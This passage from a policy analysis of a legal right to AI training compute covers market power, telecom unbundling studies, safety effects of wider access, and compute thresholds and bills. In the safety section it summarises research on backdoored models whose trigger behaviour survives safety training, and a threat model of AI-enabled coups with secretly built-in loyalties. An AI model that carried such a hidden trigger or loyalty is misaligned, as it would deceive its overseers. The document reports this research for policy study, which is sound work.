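Supporters of regulation reply that a dominant seller may already be supplying too little. If one company owned all 100 units, it could rent them all at $2.74 an hour or only 80 at $3.80. The higher price would bring in 11% more revenue, so the company would leave 20 units idle. A price cap of $2.74 would remove its reason to do this, and supply would rise.

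With five sellers of 20 units each, withholding supply is no longer profitable. A seller that left half its chips idle might raise the price to about $3.27, but its own income would fall by 40% and its competitors would get most of the benefit. A price cap can therefore raise or lower supply, depending on how much competition there is.

A high market share does not settle whether companies are keeping compute scarce. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers. The pace of building is better evidence, since companies trying to keep compute scarce would be unlikely to spend heavily on adding to it. The hyperscalers spent $156 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI projected $770 billion for the year and more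 than $1 trillion for 2027. This spending takes up most of their operating profits.

Market power is more plausible further up the supply chain. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. Nvidia faces more competition than that figure suggests, because Google and Amazon have their own chips. If the shortage starts with chips or memory, a duty on cloud companies does not address its cause.

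Cloud companies could also shut out a rival without reducing the total supply. Suppose one of the two rich developers owns all 100 units and refuses to rent to the other. It uses 45 itself and rents 50 to the small developers, so there is one frontier run and all ten small developers get the compute they want. An equal-terms rule would let the rival bid for 45 units. There would then be two frontier runs, but only two small developers would have compute. Here a right to be served widens access at the frontier and narrows it for small developers, the reverse of the larger reserve's effect.

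Korinek and Vipra consider this kind of exclusion a serious risk when cloud companies own or invest in AI developers. They also note benefits from combining the two businesses, such as charging customers one profit margin instead of two. Their argument about exclusion is mainly theoretical, and the large deals between rivals since then suggest that cloud companies will supply a competitor that pays enough, though a company with fewer competitors might not.

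### How many frontier developers the market can support

Even with equal access to chips, the market may not support many frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to the cost structure of AI models. Training is a large fixed cost, adapting the model to a new use costs less, and each answer costs very little. The developer with the most users can spread its training cost over more sales. One model can also serve many industries, so a company that trains it for programmers can sell it to lawyers too.

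As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size supports fewer developers. Suppose customers pay $20 billion a year above the cost of running the models, and each developer must spend $4 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support five developers. If that cost triples to $12 billion while the $20 billion doubles to $40 billion, the market can support only three. If the $20 billion instead quadruples to $80 billion, it can support six. Price competition would lower the number of developers in each case, because it reduces what customers pay.

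Korinek and Vipra do not predict which will grow faster, and the market can change quickly. The first draft of their paper, from September 2023, described a market that OpenAI led by a wide margin with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and competition had pushed prices close to the cost of running the models. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

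Entry has since become more expensive, but the market has also grown quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That growth could pay for a much larger training budget, but it helps a new developer only if customers will switch. Korinek and Vipra also worry about a feedback loop in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. The leader could then pull away even if its rivals had as many chips.

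A guaranteed share of compute might therefore help a new developer reach the frontier once but not stay there. To stay, the developer would have to earn enough from its first model to pay for the next, or receive a much larger share each time. Users' access to frontier AI also matters. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) points out that forecasts of large productivity gains assume many people can use powerful, affordable AI, which depends largely on competition.

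### What happened when telephone companies had to share

Nobody has tested a sharing rule on AI compute, but governments have tried one on telephone networks. From the late 1990s, many countries made former telephone monopolies let new competitors rent the copper wires between homes and local exchanges. Under local loop unbundling, a competitor rents the bare wire and installs its own equipment in the exchange. With bitstream access, it sells internet service that runs mostly on the former monopoly's equipment.

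Grajek and Röller studied more than 70 operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. They measured each operator's stock of land, buildings and equipment, and scored each country from 0 to 1 on how many of five sharing rules it had. In a simple comparison, they found no significant effect on investment. But regulators tended to tighten the rules after the older companies had invested more, which could hide a harmful effect. To correct for this, they used factors that influence regulation but should not affect investment directly, such as the rules in similar countries and the politics of the governing parties.

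After the correction, they estimated that a rise of 0.5 in the score, about as much as western European countries' scores rose between 1997 and 2002, eventually reduced the older companies' infrastructure by 47% and increased the newcomers' total by 96%. The newcomers had started with much less, so total infrastructure across the EU still fell by €16.4 billion, or almost 23%. Each newcomer also appeared to invest less, which suggests that sharing attracted more companies but encouraged them to rent instead of build.

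The size of that loss is doubtful. Grajek and Röller read the results of their logarithmic model directly as percentages, which works for small changes but not for ones this large. The exact conversion gives a fall of about 37% for the older companies and a rise of about 160% for newcomers. On the same sample averages, the net loss shrinks from roughly €660 million per country to €130 million, or from 23% of the infrastructure to about 5%. The older companies still invest less, but newcomers make up most of the difference. Deutsche Telekom, which had to share its own network, helped fund the study. Grajek and Röller caution that they measured investment, not whether customers were better off.

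Later studies used more detailed data. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2014), in *Unbundling the incumbent*, followed about 5,500 British telephone exchanges from 2005 to 2009. They criticise country-level studies for combining places with very different conditions. In their data, unbundling increased the number of broadband customers only in the early years, but it kept raising average speeds. The entire gain in speed came from the newcomers' own connections. Competition from cable, which had its own network and no duty to share it, increased both speed and the number of customers.

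*Unbundling the incumbent and deployment of high-speed internet* (Bourreau, Grzybowski and Hasbi, 2019) reports a less favourable result from about 36,000 municipalities in France. Places with more competitors on the old copper network had less high-speed broadband in 2015. A company deciding whether to upgrade compares its profit after the upgrade with its profit before. More competitors reduce both, so they could either raise or lower the gain from upgrading.

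In Bourreau and colleagues' model, competition on old equipment encourages investment when the new equipment is much better and discourages it when the improvement is small. One version measures profit in arbitrary units and gives the old technology a quality of 0. If the new technology has a quality of 0.2, the gain from upgrading falls from 0.107 with one competitor to 0.083 with four. If it has a quality of 0.9, the same increase in competitors raises the gain from 0.76 to 0.81.

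Other results are also mixed:

- Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek (2018), in *Speeding Up the Internet*, found that stricter sharing rules reduced fibre investment by the former monopolies in 27 EU countries. Cable companies, which accounted for the largest share of fibre investment, were unaffected.
- In Japan, a study that Bourreau and colleagues summarise estimated that unbundling reduced the construction of new fibre networks by 24%. The reduction came from newcomers, not the former monopoly.
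- Calzada, García-Mariñoso and colleagues, in *Fiber deployment in Spain*, examined more than 6,000 municipalities from 2010 to 2013. The former monopoly, Telefónica, built more fibre where competitors had installed equipment to use its copper wires, and less where they relied on bitstream access.
- An earlier study of the United States and Europe, which Grajek and Röller cite, concluded that low access prices encouraged investment.

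Spain also let competitors rent the old copper wires but did not require companies to share their new fibre lines. By 2017 fibre reached 71% of Spanish households, more than in most EU countries, according to *Rollout and regulation of Fibre-To-The-Premises networks* (Frias and Pérez Martínez, 2019). The paper credits the rules among other factors, and one country's experience cannot separate their effects. Still, Spain shows that a country can require sharing on an old network while companies quickly build a new one.

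### How far the telephone evidence applies to compute

These studies mostly concern a duty to share at a regulated price, so they are more relevant to public utility regulation of compute than to equal terms at the market price. Telephone companies had usually built their copper networks decades earlier, and few competitors could afford to build a second one. By contrast, several companies are building data centres at the same time, which makes the compute market more like the parts of Britain where cable competed with the telephone network. This competition weakens the case for forced sharing, because customers already have some choice, but it also means that no single company's cutbacks would determine the total supply.

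The stock of compute also grows and ages much faster than a copper network. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60% of the chips at the end of that year are less than a year old. A law that discouraged investment would therefore affect most of the supply within a year or two, whereas a copper network would have stayed in the ground even without new investment.

In the short run, a shortage of parts could hide the effect. If TSMC can sell every chip it makes, then when a sharing rule deters one buyer, another can buy the chips. The total number of chips made would fall only later, if weaker demand led TSMC or the memory makers to build fewer factories. A rule in a single country might just move data centres elsewhere.

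The Spanish approach would exempt new data centres and require sharing only on older ones. This would protect investment but give newcomers the chips least useful for frontier training. A middle course would exempt each new site for a fixed period, such as its first two years. Builders would have to trust the government not to shorten the exemption once the site was running. Grajek and Röller found that regulators tightened the rules after companies had invested, which suggests that builders would have reason to doubt the government's commitment.

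In the 100-unit example, suppose supply grows to 260 units in the second year and the compute for a frontier run grows 4.3-fold, from 40 units to 172. Small developers still get a tenth of the total without a reserve, but a fifth with one. The last two rows apply the two readings of Grajek and Röller's estimate.

| Second year | Total units | Rich developers | Small developers | Frontier run possible? |
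|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 260 | 234 | 26 | Yes, one |
| Reserve, no effect on building | 260 | 208 | 52 | Yes, one |
| Reserve, supply 5% lower | 247 | 198 | 49 | Yes, one |
| Reserve, supply 23% lower | 200 | 160 | 40 | No |

After an even split, neither rich developer has the 172 units needed for a frontier run, so each such run in the table requires one to buy roughly half to three-quarters of the other's compute. Small developers gain from the reserve in every case, and would lose only if the reserve cut the total supply by more than half. Lower investment would hurt the rich developers and the people who use their models. At the larger estimate, nobody could train a model on the expected scale that year, and frontier users would have to wait for one or use a smaller model.

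## Safety effects of wider access to training compute

A law that gives more people compute also gives some of them the means to do harm. Others would use the same chips to check leading developers' claims about their models or study how to make models safer. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends heavily on how much compute people get.

### Why more developers could mean more danger

The argument against wider access is that if more people have compute, more people can train or adapt capable models, and some of them would misuse the models or take too little care. Governments would also find it harder to oversee or slow down many developers than a few.

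The premise applies best to reserves and public shares, because they give chips to new users. Even then, a university with 1,000 H100s and no experience with large training runs is unlikely to produce a dangerous model from scratch.

Carelessness may be a bigger problem than malice, because a single developer can release a model that all the others would have held back. If five developers have each built the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. The calculation assumes that developers make their mistakes independently. Sharing test results would lower the risk.

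Competition can also lead developers to skip precautions. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Adding teams can raise the risk of disaster, especially if success depends more on taking risks than on skill. This result concerns teams with a real chance of winning, so a sixth frontier developer could put pressure on the other five, but universities fine-tuning small models would not, even if there were many of them.

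The number of capable developers matters most if they need to pause development. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) discuss a proposal for frontier developers to pause together when they find a capability too dangerous to pursue. They think a pause would probably work only while few developers had that capability. A long pause would need strict oversight of compute around the world, because more and more developers could afford to break it.

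### Different risks at different scales

| Activity | Compute needed | Main danger | Rights that could add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a closed model | None of the user's own | Misuse that gets past the developer's safeguards | None |
| Running or fine-tuning an open-weight model | From about 30 GPU-hours | Users remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | A share, but only slightly |
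| Training a smaller model from scratch | 70,000 to 7 million GPU-hours | A specialised model with a dangerous skill | A share, or a reserve for small customers |
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of GPU-hours | New dangerous capabilities, races and loss of control | Any right that adds a frontier developer or stops governments setting limits |

A right to a share of training compute would add little risk from fine-tuning, because the compute for fine-tuning is already cheap. Someone who wants to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model can rent 30 GPU-hours for about $80. The harder parts are getting a capable model, knowing how to adapt it and carrying out the harm. A free allocation from a public body would also leave a record of who received it.

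Some dangerous models may not need much compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, or about 70 hours on one H100 GPU. They worry that other specialised biology models could help people make weapons. No plausible limit on compute would stop people from training models of that size, so other protections are needed, such as controls on laboratory materials.

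A right to compute could change frontier training more than any other activity. Few organisations can pay to train frontier models, so a law that supplied or protected enough chips could change how many train them.

### How cheaper training spreads capabilities

Training gets cheaper every year even if no law changes. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. They distinguish two consequences, using terms from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Developers with the largest budgets therefore keep moving ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

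Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, those rates cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 3.6 each year. If a dangerous capability now takes a $1 billion training run, at that rate it would cost about $280 million a year from now.

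| Training budget | Years until it can pay for the capability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 |
| $100 million | 1.8 |
| $24 million (the startup's 1,000 H100s for a year) | 2.9 |
| $150,000 (an equal share of NAIRR among 800 projects) | 6.9 |

By the time the startup reaches that point, the leader's $1 billion buys what would cost $42 billion today. The leader may be able to use its better models for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before others can use weaker models to exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in every field. In biology, even a much better model might not find a cure for something a weaker model helped to design.

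A right to compute changes who holds the chips without making training cheaper for everyone. If a law doubled the startup's compute, the startup would reach the capability about six and a half months sooner. If the extra chips came from the leader, the leader would be delayed by only a week. Small transfers would therefore shorten the leader's head start over the startup, but to end it, the law would have to give the startup about forty times as many chips.

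The example assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone can use the same methods. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and publish less about how they train, both of which lengthen the wait for everyone else. But when a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without waiting for training to get cheaper.

### How far behind open-weight models were in 2026

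Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight model AISI had tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" because defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

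AISI warned that open-weight models might not match the next advance as quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gave it a cybersecurity score of 160, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 157 for GPT-5.4, which was released in March. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month gap on these scores, some of which come from only a few tests.

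These scores show both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. Anyone could download a model that scored about as high as the best model of the previous spring, while the top score among closed models had risen from 165 to 171.

The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on general tests but not in hacking, which British and American government testers examined in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A general capability index can therefore make a dangerous skill seem more widespread than it is.

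Models that lag behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six versions of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at about $1,000 per version. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks it was given.

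Evidence of actual harm is less clear. In early October, Epoch AI reported that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", followed later that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, regards it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that people were fixing the flaws. Disclosures measure how many flaws people find, which can rise because of defenders as well as attackers.

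In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. The claim is true of abilities already in open-weight models but less convincing for the newest abilities, since restricting a closed model still gave defenders about half a year to prepare.

The time defenders have to prepare depends on how far the best open-weight model trails the closed frontier, and hardly at all on how many open-weight models exist. Ten new developers releasing models weaker than GLM-5.3 would leave that gap unchanged, while one that matched the frontier and released its weights would eliminate it. A right to compute would therefore affect this risk mainly if it helped a company like Z.ai or Moonshot train a better model, and both companies reached their current level without such a right.

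### How wider access could reduce risk

Governments learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results they report. Independent researchers with their own chips can check some of those results by repeating a published experiment or testing whether a safety method works on other models.

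Some safety research also requires control over a model's parameters. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly when they saw a particular trigger, then found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A university could run similar experiments on open-weight models with a modest grant of compute. AISI also uses open weights for some of its safety work, and counts such research among the benefits of releasing them. The same skills would let someone create a deliberately harmful model, but publishing the results warns developers about a weakness they might have missed.

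Outsiders can check a closed model only if the developer permits it or a law requires it. The federal government was moving towards requiring such checks in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Another argument for wider access is that it could reduce the risk of a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that very advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a country. Someone who wants to overthrow a government today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that outperform top experts in fields such as military strategy and hacking could replace many of those people. The danger would grow if the systems were loyal only to an institution's leaders, if someone had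 secretly built in such a loyalty, or if only a few people had access to the most powerful systems. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to attempt a coup.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share frontier systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Neither measure requires thousands of developers. Sharing finished models addresses exclusive access directly, whereas providing compute does so only if someone uses it to build a model nearly as strong. Buying from independent providers requires at least a few frontier developers, so a right that stopped a cloud company from denying chips to a competitor could help.

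The safety arguments are hardest to reconcile on whether to add another frontier developer. A sixth developer would make it less likely that one group will have abilities nobody else can match, but it would also add to the pressure to race, and any pause would have to cover one more company. People who worry mainly about coups have reason to accept these drawbacks, but people who worry mainly about accidents do not. Both groups can agree on giving outsiders more supervised access to existing models.

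Davidson and colleagues also worry about heads of state, so letting government decide who gets compute is not enough. A president who could cut off any developer's chips could use that power against a company that refused to cooperate. A right to buy or rent compute without government restriction would offer some protection, because officials would have to justify a cutoff in court. A public compute scheme would offer less protection if officials could withdraw grants at will.

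### How large a grant serves these aims

The table uses the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour and compares each grant with the 660 million GPU-hours estimated for GPT-6 Astra's training run.

| Grant for one year, GPU-hours | Value | What it could support | Share of Astra's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $27,000 | Over 300 small fine-tuning jobs, or a compressed Kimi K3 for 23 days | 0.0015% |
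| 160,000 | $440,000 | A compressed Kimi K3 all year, or two small models from scratch | 0.02% |
| 1 million | $2.7 million | Training runs of 10^24 FLOP | 0.15% |
| 7 million | $19 million | A model trained with about half of GPT-4's compute | 1% |
| 70 million | $190 million | A run of 10^26 FLOP | 11% |

Grants of up to about a million GPU-hours would cover most work on checking AI models and making them safer, without turning a recipient into a frontier developer. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and training in a year, which would buy about 51 million GPU-hours at October rental prices. It had a skilled team and still trailed the leaders, so a laboratory with a million GPU-hours, about a fiftieth of that amount, would be very unlikely to overtake the leaders.

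These limits work only if recipients cannot combine their grants. Fifty-one laboratories with a million GPU-hours each would together have as much compute as MiniMax. A scheme that lets recipients sell their grants is therefore riskier than one that schedules each project separately, even if both hand out the same total.

A government might instead want to create another frontier developer, for example to reduce its dependence on existing companies. Its grants would have to provide at least tens of millions of GPU-hours a year, and it would have to deal with the added risk of racing between developers. It could attach stricter conditions to these few large grants than to hundreds of small ones.

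### Identifying customers

Many legal rights have conditions. For example, anyone who passes the test and meets the other requirements can get a driving licence. A right to be served or to receive a share of compute could likewise depend on customers proving their identity, following safety rules and reporting accidents.

Heim and colleagues want the companies that supply compute to help enforce such conditions, much as banks check for money laundering and airlines verify passengers' identities. Compute providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify certain facts about their customers and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. These duties would apply mainly at the frontier, where there are few customers and checking each one costs very little compared with what it pays to rent compute. They would also cover companies that supply only themselves, because Google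 or Meta could otherwise avoid the checks by training on its own chips.

The United States came close to requiring compute providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for these reports, and Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes the draft rule that followed in January 2024. Providers would have had to report the training run and the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

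California dropped a similar idea. Its vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers, but the state's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The federal chip rule of November 2026 gives data-centre owners a reason to check whether a large customer is Chinese, but does not require them to find out what an American customer is training.

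Checking customers' identities works best for very large training runs. A customer could in theory split a run among providers so that none of them saw its full size, but this is difficult because standard training needs fast links between chips. A fine-tuning job of 30 GPU-hours is easy to hide. A law that made every customer with such a small job prove its identity would burden thousands of students and catch few criminals, because criminals could use a false name or their own computer.

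### What compute providers can see

A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can measure how the chips behave without reading the customer's files. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate the FLOP used.

A customer that rents fewer than about 3,200 H100s for a year cannot reach 10^26 FLOP on them in 16-bit arithmetic, even if the chips run at full speed the whole time. A startup with 1,000 could do at most 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Lower-precision arithmetic roughly doubles the speed, so a provider would need to account for it when estimating a customer's maximum compute.

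These measurements do not show what the model can do. Heim and colleagues say providers cannot currently check what data went into a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the code and data. They hope confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of the chip, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

Privacy law makes roughly the same distinction. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but under the third-party doctrine it gives little protection to information that people have given to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), for example, the Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to collect the numbers a man dialled, because the phone company already had them. Lu thinks that compute usage and payment records would probably fall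 under this doctrine too.

She expects courts to protect encrypted models and training data more strongly, because customers who encrypt their files show they want to keep the contents from the provider. If the government made a provider inspect the files, the provider could count as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to the search. Consent in the terms of service might not be enough if the terms were vague.

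Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. That claim is more doubtful, because a 1994 federal law already requires phone companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority can tap calls. But the law does not require phone companies to break encryption to which they have no key, so it is only a partial precedent for making cloud companies write decryption tools.

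The 2024 draft rule depended partly on whether a model could help with malicious cyber activity, which a provider cannot tell from the number of chips a customer uses. A rule that required providers to report only each customer's identity and compute use in FLOP would be easier to defend in court, but it would miss small models with dangerous capabilities.

### Compute thresholds

Laws that regulate frontier developers often define whom they cover by training compute, measured in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk.

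California's SB 53, the law that also created CalCompute, requires developers that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a basic report on each model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law leaves the content of the plan largely to the developers, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a California legislative committee's study of the bill.

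If the startup used its 1,000 H100s for a single year-long run, it would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but use only about an eighth of the compute needed to reach California's, and about a seventy-fifth of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. Thresholds cover more small developers every year unless lawmakers raise them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and there is a case for raising it, though a company can now build a more capable model with 10^25 FLOP than it could in 2023.

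A revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but it can also exempt well-funded frontier developers that have no sales. The draft federal Great American AI Act would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A laboratory could have raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model without being covered. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act closed this gap by applying its basic duties to anyone who crossed the compute threshold. Its strictest duties would have applied to about five companies.

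### Whether these rules would survive a strict test

Montana's act does not apply to California or the EU. If Montana copied their rules, a developer could argue that the rules were not "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored". The act's list of compelling interests does not include catastrophic harm from AI, but the state could reply that the list is open-ended and that the Legislature itself recorded industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computers "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". A court would probably accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest.

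A copy of SB 53 would then have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, because a duty to publish a report hardly restricts what a company does with its chips, and few measures are less intrusive. Requiring customer identification for very large compute rentals would probably survive for the same reason. Requiring it for every $80 fine-tuning job would probably fail, because the rule would cover far more activity than the danger justifies.

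Copying the EU's rules would be riskier for the state because the government would have to explain why a model trained with about a hundredth of the leading model's compute needs special testing. Letting the developer prove its model harmless would help the government, but it would also shift the burden of proof onto the developer, which is the opposite of the Montana act's purpose.

A cap on the size of training runs would be the hardest limit to defend. The developer would argue that the state could let it train the model, test the result and stop the release if the model proved dangerous. The state could answer that thieves might steal the weights before release, or that the company might misuse the model internally. Those are serious reasons, but the word "demonstrably" means the state must give evidence, which it can't do for a disaster that has never happened. Supporters of the right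 would insist on proof because officials could otherwise justify almost any limit with a hypothetical danger. Critics reply that proof of some disasters would come too late to prevent them.

### Federal limits on AI development

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would regulate frontier developers directly, but none had passed. These bills would conflict with a right to compute only if that right applied nationally, under a federal law or the Constitution. The last column assumes a national right with Montana's strict test.

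| Proposal | Main requirement | Probable result under the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Safety reports, incident reports and, for the largest developers, independent checks | Survives |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers must be able to shut their systems down | Survives |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Uncertain |
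| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and possible limits on growth | Evaluators probably survive; growth limits need strong evidence |

The reporting duties described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) would not restrict which models companies can train. *The Frontier Act* (2026) also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The kill switch bill described in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* would similarly require a precaution without limiting model size.

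A legal right to compute could affect limits on releasing models, such as those in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Montana's definition of computational resources includes algorithms and machine learning, so a finished model would count as one. A developer could then argue that the government should block only models that fail a safety test, instead of making every advanced model wait for approval.

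The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting compute itself. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. Compute is one of those inputs. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months.

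More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill this office announced would only track how AI systems help to build their successors, so it would raise few problems under a strict test. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Under the same test, defenders of the ban would have to show that no weaker rule could prevent the harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that neither this ban nor two rival Senate bills had a date for a vote.

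If the national right were an ordinary statute, the SAFE AI Act would have to override it clearly. Otherwise a developer could argue that each limit CAISI set also had to pass the strict test. A court might suspend a limit during the lawsuit, and at the recent pace of progress, a six-month delay could make the limit useless.

Growth limits need not conflict with a right to a share. In the example with 100 units of compute, capping each rich developer at 40 units would free 20, enough to supply four small developers in full. Two frontier runs could still go ahead. But a lasting cap would keep the leaders at the same level while others caught up. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers could afford to reach the cap each year, and a right that gave them extra chips would help them reach it sooner. The government would then have more companies to inspect, all close to the same dangerous capability.

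### Refusing customers for cause

A legal right to buy or rent training compute could exclude dangerous customers. Common carriers have long been able to refuse badly packed explosives, and US airlines may refuse passengers who might endanger a flight. An equal-terms rule for compute could let sellers turn away anyone who hides their identity, lacks a required licence or has broken safety rules. Such refusals would not be discrimination as long as the seller applied the same conditions to everyone.

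It is difficult to settle who should decide whether a customer has broken the rules. Cloud companies already make such decisions. Pilz and colleagues mention that Amazon's cloud arm dropped Parler, a social media site popular with the far right, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A company free to choose its customers can act quickly in an emergency. But if a seller with a duty to serve could define "unsafe" however it liked, the duty would have little effect.

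A seller that also trains models could deny a competitor chips by calling its project dangerous. It could also learn the competitor's methods by demanding details of the project for a safety check. Even an honest seller has a financial reason to be stricter with small customers. Refusing the startup would cost the seller $24 million a year, while refusing Anthropic would cost SpaceX up to $15 billion. Sellers acting alone might therefore turn away many harmless small developers and keep serving the few large ones whose models pose the greatest risks.

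Under a 1961 American gambling law, law enforcement agencies rather than phone companies decide whether to cut off a customer for illegal betting. When an agency notifies a company in writing that a customer is using the line this way, the company must give the customer reasonable notice and then end the service. The company is protected from liability for complying, and the customer can ask a court or regulator to restore the service.

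A similar rule for compute could let a safety regulator order sellers to refuse a customer and publish its reasons, and the customer could appeal to an independent body. Sellers could still suspend a customer on their own in an emergency, but only for a few days unless the regulator agreed. The appeal would have to be fast, because 1,000 idle H100s waste about $66,000 in rent each day, and a startup that won after six months would have lost half of its planned year of training.
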